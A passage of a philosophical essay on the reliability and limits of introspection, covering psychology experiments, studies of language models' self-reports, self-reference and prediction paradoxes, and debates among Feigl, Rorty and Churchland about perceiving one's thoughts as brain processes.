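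This shows only that we detect less than we think, and perhaps the brain fills in the rest of the experience. So Schwitzgebel asks people to attend to part of the scene without looking directly at it. After some practice, most of them decide that only a tiny, shifting area is clear and that they were wrong before. He thinks they made the mistake because they checked each part of the scene by looking at it, as a child might think the fridge light is always on because it is on whenever he opens the door. If Schwitzgebel has talked them into an error and everything does look sharp, they are wrong now. Either way, careful people have made a large mistake about their experience at the time.

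Experts disagree too. In 2002 philosophers of mind spent a week of a summer seminar discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any mental pictures, words or emotions that come with it. At the end, seventeen said yes and eight said no. Either the eight had failed to find a feel that they have all day, or the seventeen had reported a kind of experience that doesn't exist.

Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that people's experiences differ enough for all their conflicting reports to be right. People's livers vary, he says, but only within limits. If one person saw a whole room sharply and another saw only a thumbnail's worth, we would expect them to do very differently on eye tests, and they don't.

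He agrees with Nisbett and Wilson that people trust introspection so much partly because almost nothing corrects them. Someone who misjudges the height of a step will trip, but someone who misdescribes her visual experience carries on as before, and usually nobody contradicts her. The informed subject is unusual because she has a screen that can show her the mistake.

Still, Schwitzgebel grants that if you look straight at something bright red in good light and judge that you are having an experience of red, it is hard to see how you could be wrong, except by using the wrong word. He also thinks we may be unable to be wrong about whether we are conscious at all. The informed subject is looking at a red apple in good light, so she is in about the best position anyone could be in to judge her own experience.

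### What kind of ability it is

We can explain this mixture of successes and failures in different ways, depending on what we think introspection is.

One idea is that the brain monitors some of its own states, much as it monitors the world through the senses. John Locke wrote in 1690 that we might call this ability "internal Sense", and D. M. Armstrong and William Lycan are among its modern defenders. The monitoring needn't cover everything. A car's dashboard shows the fuel level but not the timing of the sparks, so a driver can know that the tank is half full without knowing how the engine burns the fuel. This fits the person who knows her mother's maiden name but not how she recalled it. The idea doesn't by itself explain why people so readily describe mental processes they can't monitor.

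Peter Carruthers (2009) argues in *How we know our own minds* that we know our own beliefs, desires and decisions through the same "mindreading" faculty we use to interpret other people, although we seem to observe our own thoughts directly. This explains why the women who read the job application did no better than the ones who guessed. It also explains the switched faces, since a person who sees herself holding a photograph and has been told she picked it will naturally interpret herself as having liked that face.

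As Schwitzgebel's encyclopedia article on introspection describes, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that children learn to say that they once held a false belief at about the same age as they learn to say it of someone else. A child who has just found out that a sweet box holds pencils may insist that she always thought it held pencils. If children could simply look inward and find their beliefs, we'd expect them to report their own past mistakes before they could report other people's.

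But people can tell what they are thinking while lying still in the dark, when they have no behaviour to interpret. Carruthers can answer that they interpret their inner speech and mental images, which on his theory they can introspect. So he needs something other than interpretation to explain how we know about images and sensations, including how red looks.

Other philosophers, such as Brie Gertler and Chalmers, think we know at least some experiences by *direct acquaintance*. On this view, when the informed subject attends to the redness and thinks "I'm having *this*", the experience is part of her judgment rather than something that sends a signal to it, so she can't make the judgment without having the experience. This fits the easy cases well. It explains little about the stocking example, because people aren't acquainted with the causes of their choices. It also has trouble with the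 desk example, where people attend to an experience and still get it wrong. Its defenders can reply that "it's all clear" goes well beyond "it's like *this*" and so leaves room for error. But the more they remove from the judgment to avoid error, the less anyone learns from it about what the experience is like.

Each of these accounts may be right about some mental states. A woman could monitor her hunger, interpret her reasons for marrying, and be acquainted with a pain in her foot. The accounts disagree most sharply over the redness. If a monitor detects it, the monitor could in principle signal redness when there is none, as a smoke alarm can go off without smoke. If the informed subject is acquainted with it, that kind of mistake is impossible.

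### Checking a language model's reports

Nobody can yet examine a person's brain and tell why she chose a pair of stockings. Researchers can come closer with language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. They can record everything that happens inside a model and partly work out what it means.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, studied how one version added 36 and 59. One part of the processing estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. People explain addition this way in the texts the model had learned from, and Nisbett and Wilson explained the shoppers' answers similarly.

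In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan propose counting a model's report about itself as introspective if it correctly describes something inside the model that helped cause the report. A model's story about how it wrote a poem fails this test. But they accept one modest example, in which a model wrote a sentence and correctly worked out whether its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. By Nisbett and Wilson's stricter standard this wouldn't count, because anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

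Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to rule out guesses of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best place and strength for the injection, Claude Opus 4.1, the model that did best, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. It never reported an injection in a hundred runs without one. It sometimes reported the injection before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so in those cases it can't have noticed by reading its own words.

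Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment in 2026 with large models that anyone can download. They concluded that these models can detect that something unusual has happened inside them but can't reliably identify it. When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to name a common, concrete one, such as an apple. So a report can be partly introspective and partly made up. Similarly, a person may know that a noise woke her but wrongly add that it was the cat.

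### From wrong reasons to no redness

The informed subject now has good reason to distrust much of what she believes about her mind. If the screen shows a different explanation from hers of why she called the apple lovely, or how she recognised it, she should accept the one on the screen. She might even accept what it shows about how much of the apple looks sharp to her.

It doesn't follow that she is wrong to think she has an experience. When people misjudge how much of a desk looks clear, they are wrong about what their visual experience is like, which suggests that they have one. To get from her mistakes to the conclusion that she has no good reason to believe in the redness, someone would need an argument like this:

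1. People often misjudge why and how they think, because they rely on plausible interpretations and don't observe the causes.
2. Her judgment that there is something it is like to see red comes about in a similar way, and she would make it whether or not there were any experience.
3. So the fact that she makes this judgment gives her no reason to think that it is true.

The experiments support the first step. The second is an extra premise, which the experiments with stockings and photographs don't test directly. The seminar comes closest to testing it, because either seventeen philosophers believed in a kind of experience that doesn't exist or eight failed to notice one that does. Schwitzgebel also imagines neurosurgeons who make a person judge that she is having an experience of red while they suppress the experience. If this is possible, such a judgment can be false, but it doesn't follow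 that most such judgments are.

Illusionists accept the second step and try to support it by explaining why people would believe in experience even if there weren't any. Identity theorists reject it because they think the experience is one of the processes on the screen that lead to the judgment, so taking it away would take away part of what makes her judge that she has it. Chalmers accepts that a zombie would say the same words, but thinks she still has a reason for her judgment, because she is acquainted with the redness and the zombie is not.

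## Whether a mind can hold a complete account of itself

The thought experiment assumes that the informed subject can read a complete account of her own mind. That may be impossible, because whatever she learns about her mind becomes part of it, and a complete account would have to cover that too. If so, her trouble in finding redness on the screen might come from a limit on self-knowledge rather than from anything special about experience. The limits depend on whether the account covers her mechanisms, her current state or what she will do next.

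### A text that produces itself

An artist who paints a mural of a town square on a wall in that square, and tries to show everything there, will never finish. The mural has to include a picture of itself, which has to include another, and so on. A mind that tried to represent itself completely might seem to face the same problem. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (Realpe-Gómez, 2017) describes Thomas Metzinger's solution, which he calls transparency. On this view, the brain takes its model of the world, which includes the brain itself, to be reality, so it never starts to model the model.

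Brains may well work like that, but they don't have to in order to avoid the regress. Here is an instruction for someone with a pen:

> Write this without its quotation marks, then with them: "Write this without its quotation marks, then with them:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it ends up with an exact copy of it. One such instruction has two parts, a command and a quoted text. The person following it copies the quoted text twice, first without quotation marks to make the new command, then with them to make the new quoted text. The quoted text contains no quotation of itself and doesn't need one, because following the command produces that quotation.

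The mathematician John von Neumann used this idea in the late 1940s to explain how a machine could reproduce. He had noticed that machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things make their equals. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs a working part and a tape that describes it. The machine follows the tape to build a new machine, then copies the tape and puts the copy inside. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as something to copy.

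Programmers write self-printing programs on the same plan. Stephen Kleene proved before anyone built a modern computer that such programs exist, although it can seem that programmers would have to know the finished program before they could write it, as Yanofsky (2003) notes in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*. By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any task that a program could carry out on a text supplied to it, there is a program that carries out the same task on its own text without anyone supplying it.

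If the task is printing, the theorem gives a program that prints its own text. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) has another example, a program that prints 1 when given its own text and 0 when given anything else. The task could also be simulation, in which case the program simulates itself. Svozil concludes in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) that any deterministic system that can run every possible program can contain a complete theory of itself.

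So the regress doesn't prevent a mind from containing its own full design, but that doesn't mean any actual mind does. Zhang and colleagues think there is no good evidence that today's language models have such complete access to themselves, and people aren't born with it. The informed subject would have to learn her own design from the screen. Her brain has repeating parts, so she could learn how a cone cell works once instead of relearning it for every cone. But nobody knows how short a full description of a human brain could be. If a lot depends on exactly which cell connects to which, the description may be too long for anyone to remember, and she would have to keep looking things up.

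### Ten switches

A design, like a workshop manual, leaves out the current state. A control panel with ten switches, each either up or down, can be set in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and its design doesn't specify how the switches are currently set.

Suppose that six of the switches serve as the panel's own record of its setting. Six switches have only 2⁶ = 64 settings, so the record can distinguish at most 64 of the panel's 1,024. Each setting of the six is compatible with 16 settings of the other four, and someone who looked only at the record couldn't tell which of the 16 was the real one. Adding an eleventh switch outside the record would raise the 16 to 32. If all ten switches were the record, nothing would be missing, but the panel would then record its setting only in the trivial sense that any object records its own state.

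Thomas Breuer proved a general version of this in 1995. He treated a measurement as a way of matching states of the thing measured with states of the observer. If the observer is part of the thing measured, in any nontrivial case at least two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state, so the observer can't tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that this is obvious in classical physics because a part has fewer ways to vary than the whole. According to *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations*, the theorem also holds for quantum measurements.

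A part can keep a full record of the whole only if the state of the part determines the state of the rest. If the other four switches always copied four of the six that hold the record, only 64 settings of the ten would ever occur, and the record would be complete. The informed subject's brain doesn't meet this condition. The cells in her retina, for instance, respond to whatever is in front of her, whether or not her memory has room to record it.

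Self-observation also has a limit that doesn't depend on storage space. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts proves that an observer has some properties that it can't observe perfectly, even though each is definitely present or absent. For example, a gauge can't correctly show "yes" or "no" in answer to whether it is showing "no", because either answer would be wrong. A second gauge could show the correct answer about the first.

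The informed subject's screen is like the second gauge. It isn't part of her, so it can hold a full record of her brain at noon without contradicting Breuer's theorem. Her difficulty is reading it. Svozil also wrote about Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes a year to write up much less than a year of his life and so keeps falling further behind. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* mentions that Popper discussed this puzzle in 1950. The informed subject would fall behind much faster than Shandy, since a complete record of one second of her brain would take her far longer than a second to read. But she can look up anything that interests her, such as what her colour-comparing cells were doing when she called the apple lovely.

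Reading the screen also changes her brain. Svozil points out that in classical physics an observer can disturb a system by an arbitrarily small amount. In a pair of coupled pendulums, for example, a very light one barely affects a very heavy one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum, because any measurement exchanges at least one quantum. This minimum hardly matters for the informed subject, though, because reading the screen changes her brain much more.

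### A forecast that affects what it forecasts

Popper argued in the same 1950 papers that no machine can fully forecast its own future, even in a world where everything follows fixed laws. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, traces the idea to a series of corrections. Making a forecast changes the machine, so it needs a second forecast that accounts for that change. The second forecast changes the machine too, so it needs a third, and so on. If another machine makes the forecast, the same thing happens as soon as the first machine receives it.

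Fink doubts that this is a real obstacle, because a forecaster might be able to work out all the corrections at once. Suppose a restaurant adds a service charge of 10 percent of the total, including the charge itself, to a meal that costs £90. You could start with 10 percent of £90, which makes £99, then correct that to £99.90, then to £99.99, and never finish. Or you could write

total = 90 + 0.1 × total

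and see that the total is £100. In the same way, a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can look for one that will still be true after they have reacted.

This works only if such a forecast exists. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a box with a red lamp and a blue lamp, one of which will light at noon. A superintelligent predictor knows all the laws of nature and exactly how the box works. At 11:59 it has to press a red or a blue button to show which lamp it expects to light. A simple circuit in the box detects which button was pressed and lights the lamp of the other color. The predictor will always be wrong, even though it knows this in advance.

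The informed subject can behave like the box. Suppose the screen forecasts whether she will eat the apple, and she has decided to do the opposite of whatever it shows. Then neither "yes" nor "no" can be right.

But the screen could give a probability. Call the forecast probability that she eats the apple p, and suppose she is still contrary, so that on reading p she eats it with probability 1 − p. (She could do this by spinning a wheel with the right proportions marked on it.) If the forecast is 0.9, the true probability is 0.1. If the forecast is 0.2, the true probability is 0.8. The forecast is correct if

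p = 1 − p

which gives p = 0.5. She reads 0.5, spins the wheel, and really does have an even chance of eating the apple.

Mathematicians call this a fixed point, a value that a rule leaves unchanged. At least one exists if the true probability changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. The true probability can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the true probability starts at or above it and ends at or below it, and without jumps the two must be equal at some point.

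She can still make the screen's forecast wrong if her response to it jumps suddenly, for example if she always eats the apple when the forecast is 0.5 or less and never eats it otherwise. If her response varies smoothly, the correct forecast gives her only the odds, which she could have learned by looking at the wheel, and not what she will do.

### MacKay's argument

Most people aren't this contrary, and a forecast of what they will do may not bother them. But Donald MacKay, a British neuroscientist, argued that even they would never have to accept a forecast they were given.

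The idea came to MacKay in about 1952, while imagining an instrument that would let you look at any part of your own brain (an "autocerebroscope"). Some states of your visual system would be invisible to you, because seeing them would change them. By 1960 MacKay had turned this into an argument about beliefs. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay’s Contribution to Theology and Science*, reconstructs it. Applied to the apple, it runs roughly as follows:

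1. Suppose that her brain is as predictable as clockwork, and that any change in what she believes is also a change in her brain.
2. A scientist examines her brain without disturbing it, and works out from its state that she will eat the apple.
3. The scientist's calculation is about a brain that doesn't believe this forecast, because she hasn't heard it.
4. If she comes to believe the forecast, her brain is no longer in that state, so the calculation no longer applies to her.
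5. So until she makes up her mind, there is no forecast that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.

MacKay contrasts this with astronomy. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he says anyone who accepts the theory and data behind an eclipse forecast should give it their "unconditional assent". The eclipse will happen on the same date whatever you believe about it.

The fixed-point reply seems to refute step 5. The scientist could look for a forecast that will come true if she believes it. In Coghill's example, a scientist who looked at Coghill's brain before a hotel breakfast could predict that he would have the full English without beans. If the scientist told him so, he would believe it and still not have the beans.

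In reply, MacKay agreed that she would be right to believe such a forecast but denied that she would be wrong to disbelieve it. The scientist chose the forecast so that it would be true of a brain that believed it. If she disbelieved it, her brain would be in a different state and the calculation wouldn't apply. So she still has no unconditional obligation to believe the forecast.

Coghill and the philosopher William Hasker both noticed a weakness in this answer. The scientist can also predict that she will believe the forecast. The forecast might have failed if she had disbelieved it, but she was never going to. Hasker complained that no forecast could meet MacKay's standard, so it is unsurprising that none does. Coghill adds that MacKay's own definition of freedom requires her to be able to falsify the forecast, and in this case she can't.

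J. W. N. Watkins, who agreed with MacKay that free choices are not predetermined, disliked the idea that a forecast of someone's choice could be true for the scientist but not for her. Coghill avoids this by separating the claim that she will eat the apple from the claim that she will eat it if her brain is in a certain state. She can accept the second claim as readily as the scientist can, whether or not her brain is in that state now. Coghill still thinks that telling her the forecast leaves her future open, because her brain is then no longer in the state the forecast was about. But it is in some other state, and if brains are like clockwork, that state also settles what she will do, even if nobody has calculated it yet.

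MacKay conceded to Watkins that distant observers who keep quiet can be right about what she will choose. So the argument limits what she can usefully be told, but her choice may still be settled. Even a silent observer's forecast can fail, though. Takács reports an argument by Victor Gijsbers that if a contrary machine can carry out the forecaster's method, it can work out the forecast for itself and do the opposite. Turing's proof about which programs ever stop uses a similar argument. It follows that no single method can forecast everything, though a particular machine might still be easy to forecast by a method it can't carry out.

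### What the informed subject can still know

The screen can show a contrary reader how she reacts to forecasts, even though it can't show her whether she will eat the apple. It might show that she will do the opposite of whatever it forecasts about the apple, and she can believe this and be right. Similarly, anyone who understands the box with the lamps knows exactly why nobody can win against it.

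A person who learns about her own mechanisms may change some of them. A shopper who finds out that she tends to pick the stockings on the right may start looking at the ones on the left. But reading about cone cells won't change how hers respond. A complete account can also describe how reading it will affect her, since Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can use its own text.

The account can fully describe her mechanisms, though she may need the screen to store it. It can't fully describe her momentary state if she has to hold all of it in her head, and it may not be able to include a forecast of her choices that she can believe. Her question about the redness doesn't depend on that forecast, and she can look up the states it does depend on.

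The other two limits don't explain why experience seems to be missing from the screen. Even if part of her state must always escape her own record of it, that part need not be the redness. Ten switches can't hold a complete record of their own state either, and the box with the lamps defeats its predictor with a simple circuit. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes, among its results about machines, a sketch of a proof that no agent can be perfectly self-aware. If these limits were enough to produce experience, the panel would have it too. The limits also apply equally to everything about her. She can't keep a complete record of the state of the nerves that control her digestion, but she doesn't find digestion mysterious in the way she does redness.

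The limits on a mind's account of itself don't apply in the same way to other people's brains, which are what Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, was studying. She could keep a complete record of a man's brain in a filing cabinet, and her forecasts about him might all come true as long as she didn't tell him what they were. She still couldn't work out from the files how a ripe tomato looks to him.

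## Learning to perceive one's own thoughts as brain processes

So far the informed subject has had to switch between seeing a red apple and reading about her brain cells. Some philosophers have suggested that with enough practice she could notice what her cells are doing as directly as she now notices the red. The scientific account might then no longer seem to leave the red out.

### Watching your own brain

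Donald MacKay's imaginary instrument for looking at your own brain also interested Herbert Feigl, one of the first identity theorists. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, an essay first published in 1958, Feigl (1967) imagines someone who pays attention to her growing anger, or to a tune, while she watches the nerve currents in her brain on a large screen. Something on the screen builds up as she gets angrier, or slows down when the tune does. Feigl was thinking of the fluoroscope, an X-ray machine that lets a patient watch his own heart beating.

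Feigl thought this was the most direct evidence anyone could get that experiences are brain processes, but he admitted that it wouldn't be proof. A parallelist, who believes that experiences and brain processes are separate but always occur together, would expect to see exactly the same thing. Feigl preferred identity partly because it is simpler, and he argued that two views can differ even if no observation could distinguish them. In a world where nothing ever gets hot enough to melt platinum, "platinum is always solid" would fit every observation, yet it wouldn't be a law of nature. The comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because people in that world could work out from the rest of their physics that platinum would melt if heated enough. Nobody knows any physics that could settle whether two things that always occur together are identical.

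The person at the screen has two experiences, her anger and her view of the picture. Feigl claims that the picture is evidence of a brain process, and that this process is the anger. He compares her to a man lost in a jungle, who sees the trees around him, while a mapmaker in a balloon can see which part of the jungle he is in. They know the same place in different ways, so she shouldn't expect the picture to look angry. Feigl warned that the comparison could mislead, since both men use their eyes and she doesn't see her anger.

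### When the instrument and the report disagree

In a 1966 essay about this device, Feigl's colleague Paul Meehl, a psychologist, asked what we should say if the instrument's reading conflicts with the person's report. The essay appears in his *Selected Philosophical and Methodological Papers*.

Suppose a woman says an apple looks red to her, while the instrument shows the pattern that has accompanied seeing green in everyone so far. She could draw any of four conclusions, and each has a drawback.

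1. The instrument is faulty. This is the cheapest answer, and she can check it with another instrument. If they all agree, she has to try something else.
2. She is using the wrong word. Then she may be right about what she sees, but other people now have a way to set aside anything she says about her experience.
3. She has misjudged her experience. Then the apple can look green to her while she sincerely believes that it looks red, which many people find absurd.
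4. The pattern doesn't always go with green. Then one report has overturned a theory that worked for everyone else.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty discusses a similar disagreement about pain in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965). Kurt Baier had argued that the third answer makes no sense, because physiologists might show that someone is lying about a pain but never that he is mistaken about it. Smart agreed that no gadget could make him take back a report of pain. But if the gadget found nothing in common among the brain processes that accompanied his pains, he would give up the brain-process theory and perhaps become a dualist.

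Rorty thinks a single awkward report would never count for so much. He imagines Jones, who lives long after scientists have confirmed the theory in everyone else. Jones burns himself for the first time. He flinches and yells, and the instrument shows the usual pattern for pain, but he insists that he isn't in pain. He says the burn feels quite unlike being hit or stuck with a pin. Perhaps he never learned that "pain" covers burns, or perhaps burns feel different to him. Rorty thinks nothing could settle which, so he calls it an "empty compliment" to say that people can't be wrong about their own pains. They can always blame a mistake on their vocabulary, but other people can disregard what they say for the same reason.

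A complete account might settle more than Rorty expected. Feigl sketched a brain in which one area senses, another judges and a third produces speech. If Jones's brain is like that, the screen could show where the trouble arose. A fault between judging and speaking would mean he picked the wrong word, and a fault between sensing and judging would mean his judgment missed something. In the second case, it would still be unclear whether he had a pain he failed to notice or no pain at all, because that depends on which stage is the pain. The screen shows every stage, but not which one is the pain. Scientists would normally find that out by asking people, but here they can't rely on the answer.

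The informed subject is in much the same position. Her account is true, so she can't blame the screen. It is also complete, so it shows how she came to say "red", even if she was wrong to say it. But she can still doubt the list that matches patterns with colours.

### Demons and G-fibres

She could avoid such disagreements if she had only one vocabulary. In the early 1960s Paul Feyerabend suggested that the language of neuroscience might replace our talk about the mind instead of explaining it. His essay *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* argues more generally that when a broad new theory takes over from an old one, scientists replace the things the old theory described with the things the new one describes, and any words they keep change their meaning. On this view, people could abandon the mental concept of pain, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning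 things gave off. According to Closer to Truth's *Feyerabend's Revisable Disposable Mind*, scholars disagree about whether Feyerabend himself believed this would happen.

Rorty developed the idea with a story about a tribe who believe that demons cause illness. After eating sacred mushrooms, the tribe's witch doctors see a blue demon next to epileptics and a red one next to people with pneumonia. They have found that the red demon dislikes a certain mould, so they give the mould to people with pneumonia. A visitor tells them that germs cause the illness and mushrooms cause the visions. A witch doctor answers that she has shown only that demons and germs go together. She can't refute him, but he could drop the demons and avoid having to explain why only witch doctors see them and why germs can't make people ill by themselves.

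Rorty thinks physiologists might one day say the same about sensations. They could ask people to say "My G-fibres are firing" instead of "I'm in pain", and people could still describe and predict as much as before. Rorty doesn't expect anyone to make the change, since only a "fanatical materialist" would think it worth the trouble. In principle we could also drop the word "table" and talk about clouds of molecules. He thinks we say there are tables but no demons only because the word "table" is too useful to give up.

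We might lose more than Rorty allows by giving up words like "pain". In a postscript to his essay, Feigl mentions Meehl's argument that a Martian whose experiences were partly like ours would find it much easier to predict what we do. Feigl thought that an intelligent Martian with no such experiences would eventually learn to predict us too, but more slowly. Our ordinary words for experience are therefore a useful shortcut, but this doesn't show that a Martian without them would miss any fact about what we do.

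Convenience seems the wrong reason to believe in tables or pains, though. Rorty gives a better one when he explains how demons and pains differ. The demon was supposed to be both what the witch doctors saw and what made people ill. But the witch doctors were hallucinating and germs made people ill, so there is no single thing that we could call the demon. We also think of a pain as both something we notice and something that makes us pull our hand away. If the identity theorists are right, one process in the nervous system accounts for both. In that case the process is the pain, and it would be wrong to say that there are no pains.

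Rorty later wanted philosophers to abandon both the reductive and eliminative versions of the theory, along with the idea that the mind is identical with the body. *After Metaphysics* quotes this view from his book *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*.

### Hearing the notes in a colour

Paul Churchland took the suggestion from Feyerabend and Rorty and drew a much more optimistic conclusion. *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* compares a child hearing a symphony with the same person conducting it forty years later. The conductor hears separate parts and chords that she can name, where the child heard a single voice. A trained wine taster can likewise pick out sugar, tannin and acid in what other people call red wine. Churchland thinks people could learn in the same way to notice dopamine levels in part of the brain, or how fast certain neurons are firing. They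 would have to learn the neuroscience and then practise until they could recognise these states without working them out.

Churchland believes we could already learn to perceive the outside world in scientific terms. Someone who can feel that the summer air is about 21°C can learn to feel that its molecules have a mean kinetic energy of about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, because her skin already responds to that energy.

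This was part of an answer to Thomas Nagel, who had argued in letters to Churchland that we can know our mental states by introspection but could never know our brain states that way, so the two must be different. Churchland replies that this assumes what Nagel wants to prove. If pains are brain states, people have always introspected brain states but lacked the vocabulary to say so. Introspecting a brain state would feel "exactly the same" as introspecting a mental state, because it would be the same state.

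Churchland thinks that even Mary, in her black-and-white room, might manage this. A skilled musician who reads the name of an unusual chord can imagine how it sounds, then pick it out from several when they are played. Mary knows that ripe tomatoes cause, say, a firing rate of 90 hertz in a certain network. She might likewise imagine being in that state, and recognise it when she finally sees a tomato. A chord sounds like one thing until you learn to hear its notes, and a colour might have similar components. Churchland cites Edwin Land's theory that the visual system places every colour on three scales, one for each of three wavelengths of light.

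Unlike Mary, the musician has heard all the notes before. On Land's theory, a grey surface reflects the three wavelengths about equally, so Mary is like someone who has only ever heard three notes played together and equally loud. Perhaps she could imagine one of them louder than the others. But if she can't already hear them as three notes, it isn't obvious how reading about them would help.

Rorty and Churchland both imagine a woman in pain who reports on her nerve fibres. Rorty thinks she has stopped talking about sensations and that we might as well say there are none. Churchland thinks she perceives her sensations better than anyone has before, and he calls the arrival of such a science "a dawning" for our inner lives. His standard of smooth reduction favours his description, because most of what the informed subject believed about redness would still be true if she learned to say "90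 hertz" when she looked at the apple.

### Whether this is introspection

In his reply, *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* (1985), Sydney Shoemaker grants that people could learn to make such reports, and that this might help them understand their emotions. But he doubts that they would be introspecting the brain states they reported, although their reports would involve introspection in some way.

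An example in Pete Mandik's *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such* (2006) shows why someone might have this doubt. If you see steam rising from a cup, you can work out that the coffee is hot. Churchland's theory of perception implies that if the thought "hot" comes to you automatically when you see steam, you see the heat. Mandik defends this with a story about two friends in a restaurant. A man in a gorilla suit runs past. George, who does special effects for films, sees a man in a suit. John sees a gorilla, and still sees one after George tells him the truth and he believes it. George applies the idea of a man in a suit automatically, and John can't. Most materialists are like John, since they believe that their experiences are brain processes but their experiences don't strike them that way. Churchland's trained person would be like George and would automatically perceive those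 experiences as brain processes.

But she might instead be like the person who sees the steam. Perhaps she notices the redness, and the words "90 hertz" come to her only because she has learned that the two go together. A dualist, who believes that redness is a further fact, could take the same course, practise for as many years, and make the same reports just as quickly. So her success wouldn't show that redness is a brain process. This is less of a problem for Churchland than it may seem, because, as Mandik explains, he mainly wants to stop his opponents from using introspection as evidence against materialism. For that, it's enough that she might be introspecting a brain process.

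Another objection is that nobody can introspect the features of her own brain states. In 1990, Gilbert Harman asked readers to look at a tree and try to attend to their experience of it, and predicted that they would find only features of the tree. On this view, you can introspect what an experience represents (its content) but not the brain state that represents it (its vehicle). A cell's firing rate is a feature of the vehicle, so the informed subject could never introspect it.

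Mandik answers by comparing a person to a thermometer. A thermometer marked in degrees measures the temperature of the room, but the same thermometer marked in millimetres measures the height of its own mercury. A brain state also carries information about itself, and Mandik sees no reason why people couldn't learn to use that information. Mandik thinks Harman's view seems obvious only because children learn to call things blue long before anyone tells them that there are sensations of blue. If Mandik is right, this is a problem for Jackson, who now thinks that the redness Mary discovers belongs only to what her experience represents.

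However, a thermometer is read by someone else, whereas the informed subject can judge how fast her cells are firing only if some later process in her brain responds to the firing rate itself. She can look up whether her brain has the connections for this. A conductor can name the notes in a chord because her ear keeps them partly separate, but no training will let her count the cells in her ear that are responding. Suppose that two slightly different firing rates can go with exactly the same shade of red. If the informed subject's reports followed the rate, she would be introspecting something about the vehicle, the brain process that represents red, rather than just using a new word for the shade.

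In *Introspecting brain*, Crooks objects to the whole comparison between introspection and perception. He argues that Churchland assumes we perceive things around us directly. Crooks thinks the psychology of perception has shown this to be false, so there is no direct perception for introspection to resemble. His objection has some merit. A metal spoon and a wooden spoon from the same drawer are at the same temperature, but the metal one feels colder because it draws heat from your hand faster. Learning to report an average molecular energy of "6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules" instead of "warm" doesn't make a person's judgement of temperature more accurate.

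Churchland can reply that he needs only for our sensations to normally depend on what we are trying to perceive, so that we can learn to judge it reliably. He doesn't need perception to be direct in any strong sense. But the spoons still show that using a more scientific word doesn't make the sense behind it more accurate. Introspection may also be cruder than touch. Feigl thought it could give only a rough sketch of what goes on in the brain, without indicating where it happens.

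### What the training would change

Suppose the informed subject practises for years, until she can switch off the screen, look at the apple and report what certain cells are doing. When she turns the screen back on, she finds that she was right. She can now make judgments she couldn't make before. She may also find it easier to believe that the redness is a brain process, since she calls it one without thinking.

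The apple may not look any different to the informed subject. Churchland says that introspecting a brain state would feel the same as introspecting a mental state, but also that a conductor hears far more in a symphony than a child does. These claims are compatible because renaming a state doesn't change how it feels, while years of practice change the brain, so the conductor and the child are in different states when they hear the music. If the apple does come to look different to her, the processes on her screen should have changed too, and she will need an account of how this new experience comes about.

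Feigl imagined people who would need no retraining because they had learned to name their brain states as children. If neuroscientists could give every brain state a code, parents could teach their children the codes from the start. A girl might learn to say "17-9-6-53-12" where we would say that we are tense, impatient and apprehensive but hopeful. She would be naming brain states without knowing it. If she became a scientist, she would find the same codes in her textbooks, and Feigl thought this would greatly enrich their meaning.

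But the girl would have learned just as easily if her parents had used a different code for the same feeling, and the numbers don't explain why being in that state feels tense. The informed subject's new vocabulary has the same weakness that Levine found in physical explanations of how an apple and a cucumber look. If the subject learned to find three elements in the redness, they might help her understand why red is more like orange than green, but she could still ask why each element feels as it does.

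Perhaps people like Feigl's girl wouldn't ask how brain activity could be a feeling. *After Metaphysics* quotes Wittgenstein's remark that if people could see each other's nervous systems working, and adjusted their behaviour accordingly, they wouldn't have our concept of pain, though perhaps they would have a related one. Nobody has brought up children this way, but the result would matter to materialists who blame the explanatory gap on our having two separate ways of thinking about one thing. If such children read about their brains and were still amazed that this activity could be a feeling, then changing the vocabulary would not have removed the gap. If they didn't find it odd, that would be some evidence that the gap comes from how we learned to talk. A dualist could reply that people often stop asking a question without having answered it.

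In April 1954, Feigl asked Albert Einstein whether a perfect physical description of the universe would leave out the qualities of experience, which they called the universe's "internal illumination". Einstein answered that without this illumination the world would be "nothing but a pile of dirt". Feigl took this to suggest that a physical description could be complete in one way and incomplete in another. He thought the hardest task for the identity theory was to state this clearly without contradicting itself.

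## Theories on which consciousness depends on an incomplete self-model

The informed subject might learn to report on her brain cells and find that the apple looks the same as ever. It would still seem to her that there is simply a red apple in front of her and that she is simply the person looking at it. Thomas Metzinger and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano each have a theory on which she has this impression because her brain's model of itself leaves out things that her screen shows. If either is right, we can ask what would happen to her experience if someone completed that model.

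### A world that is simply there

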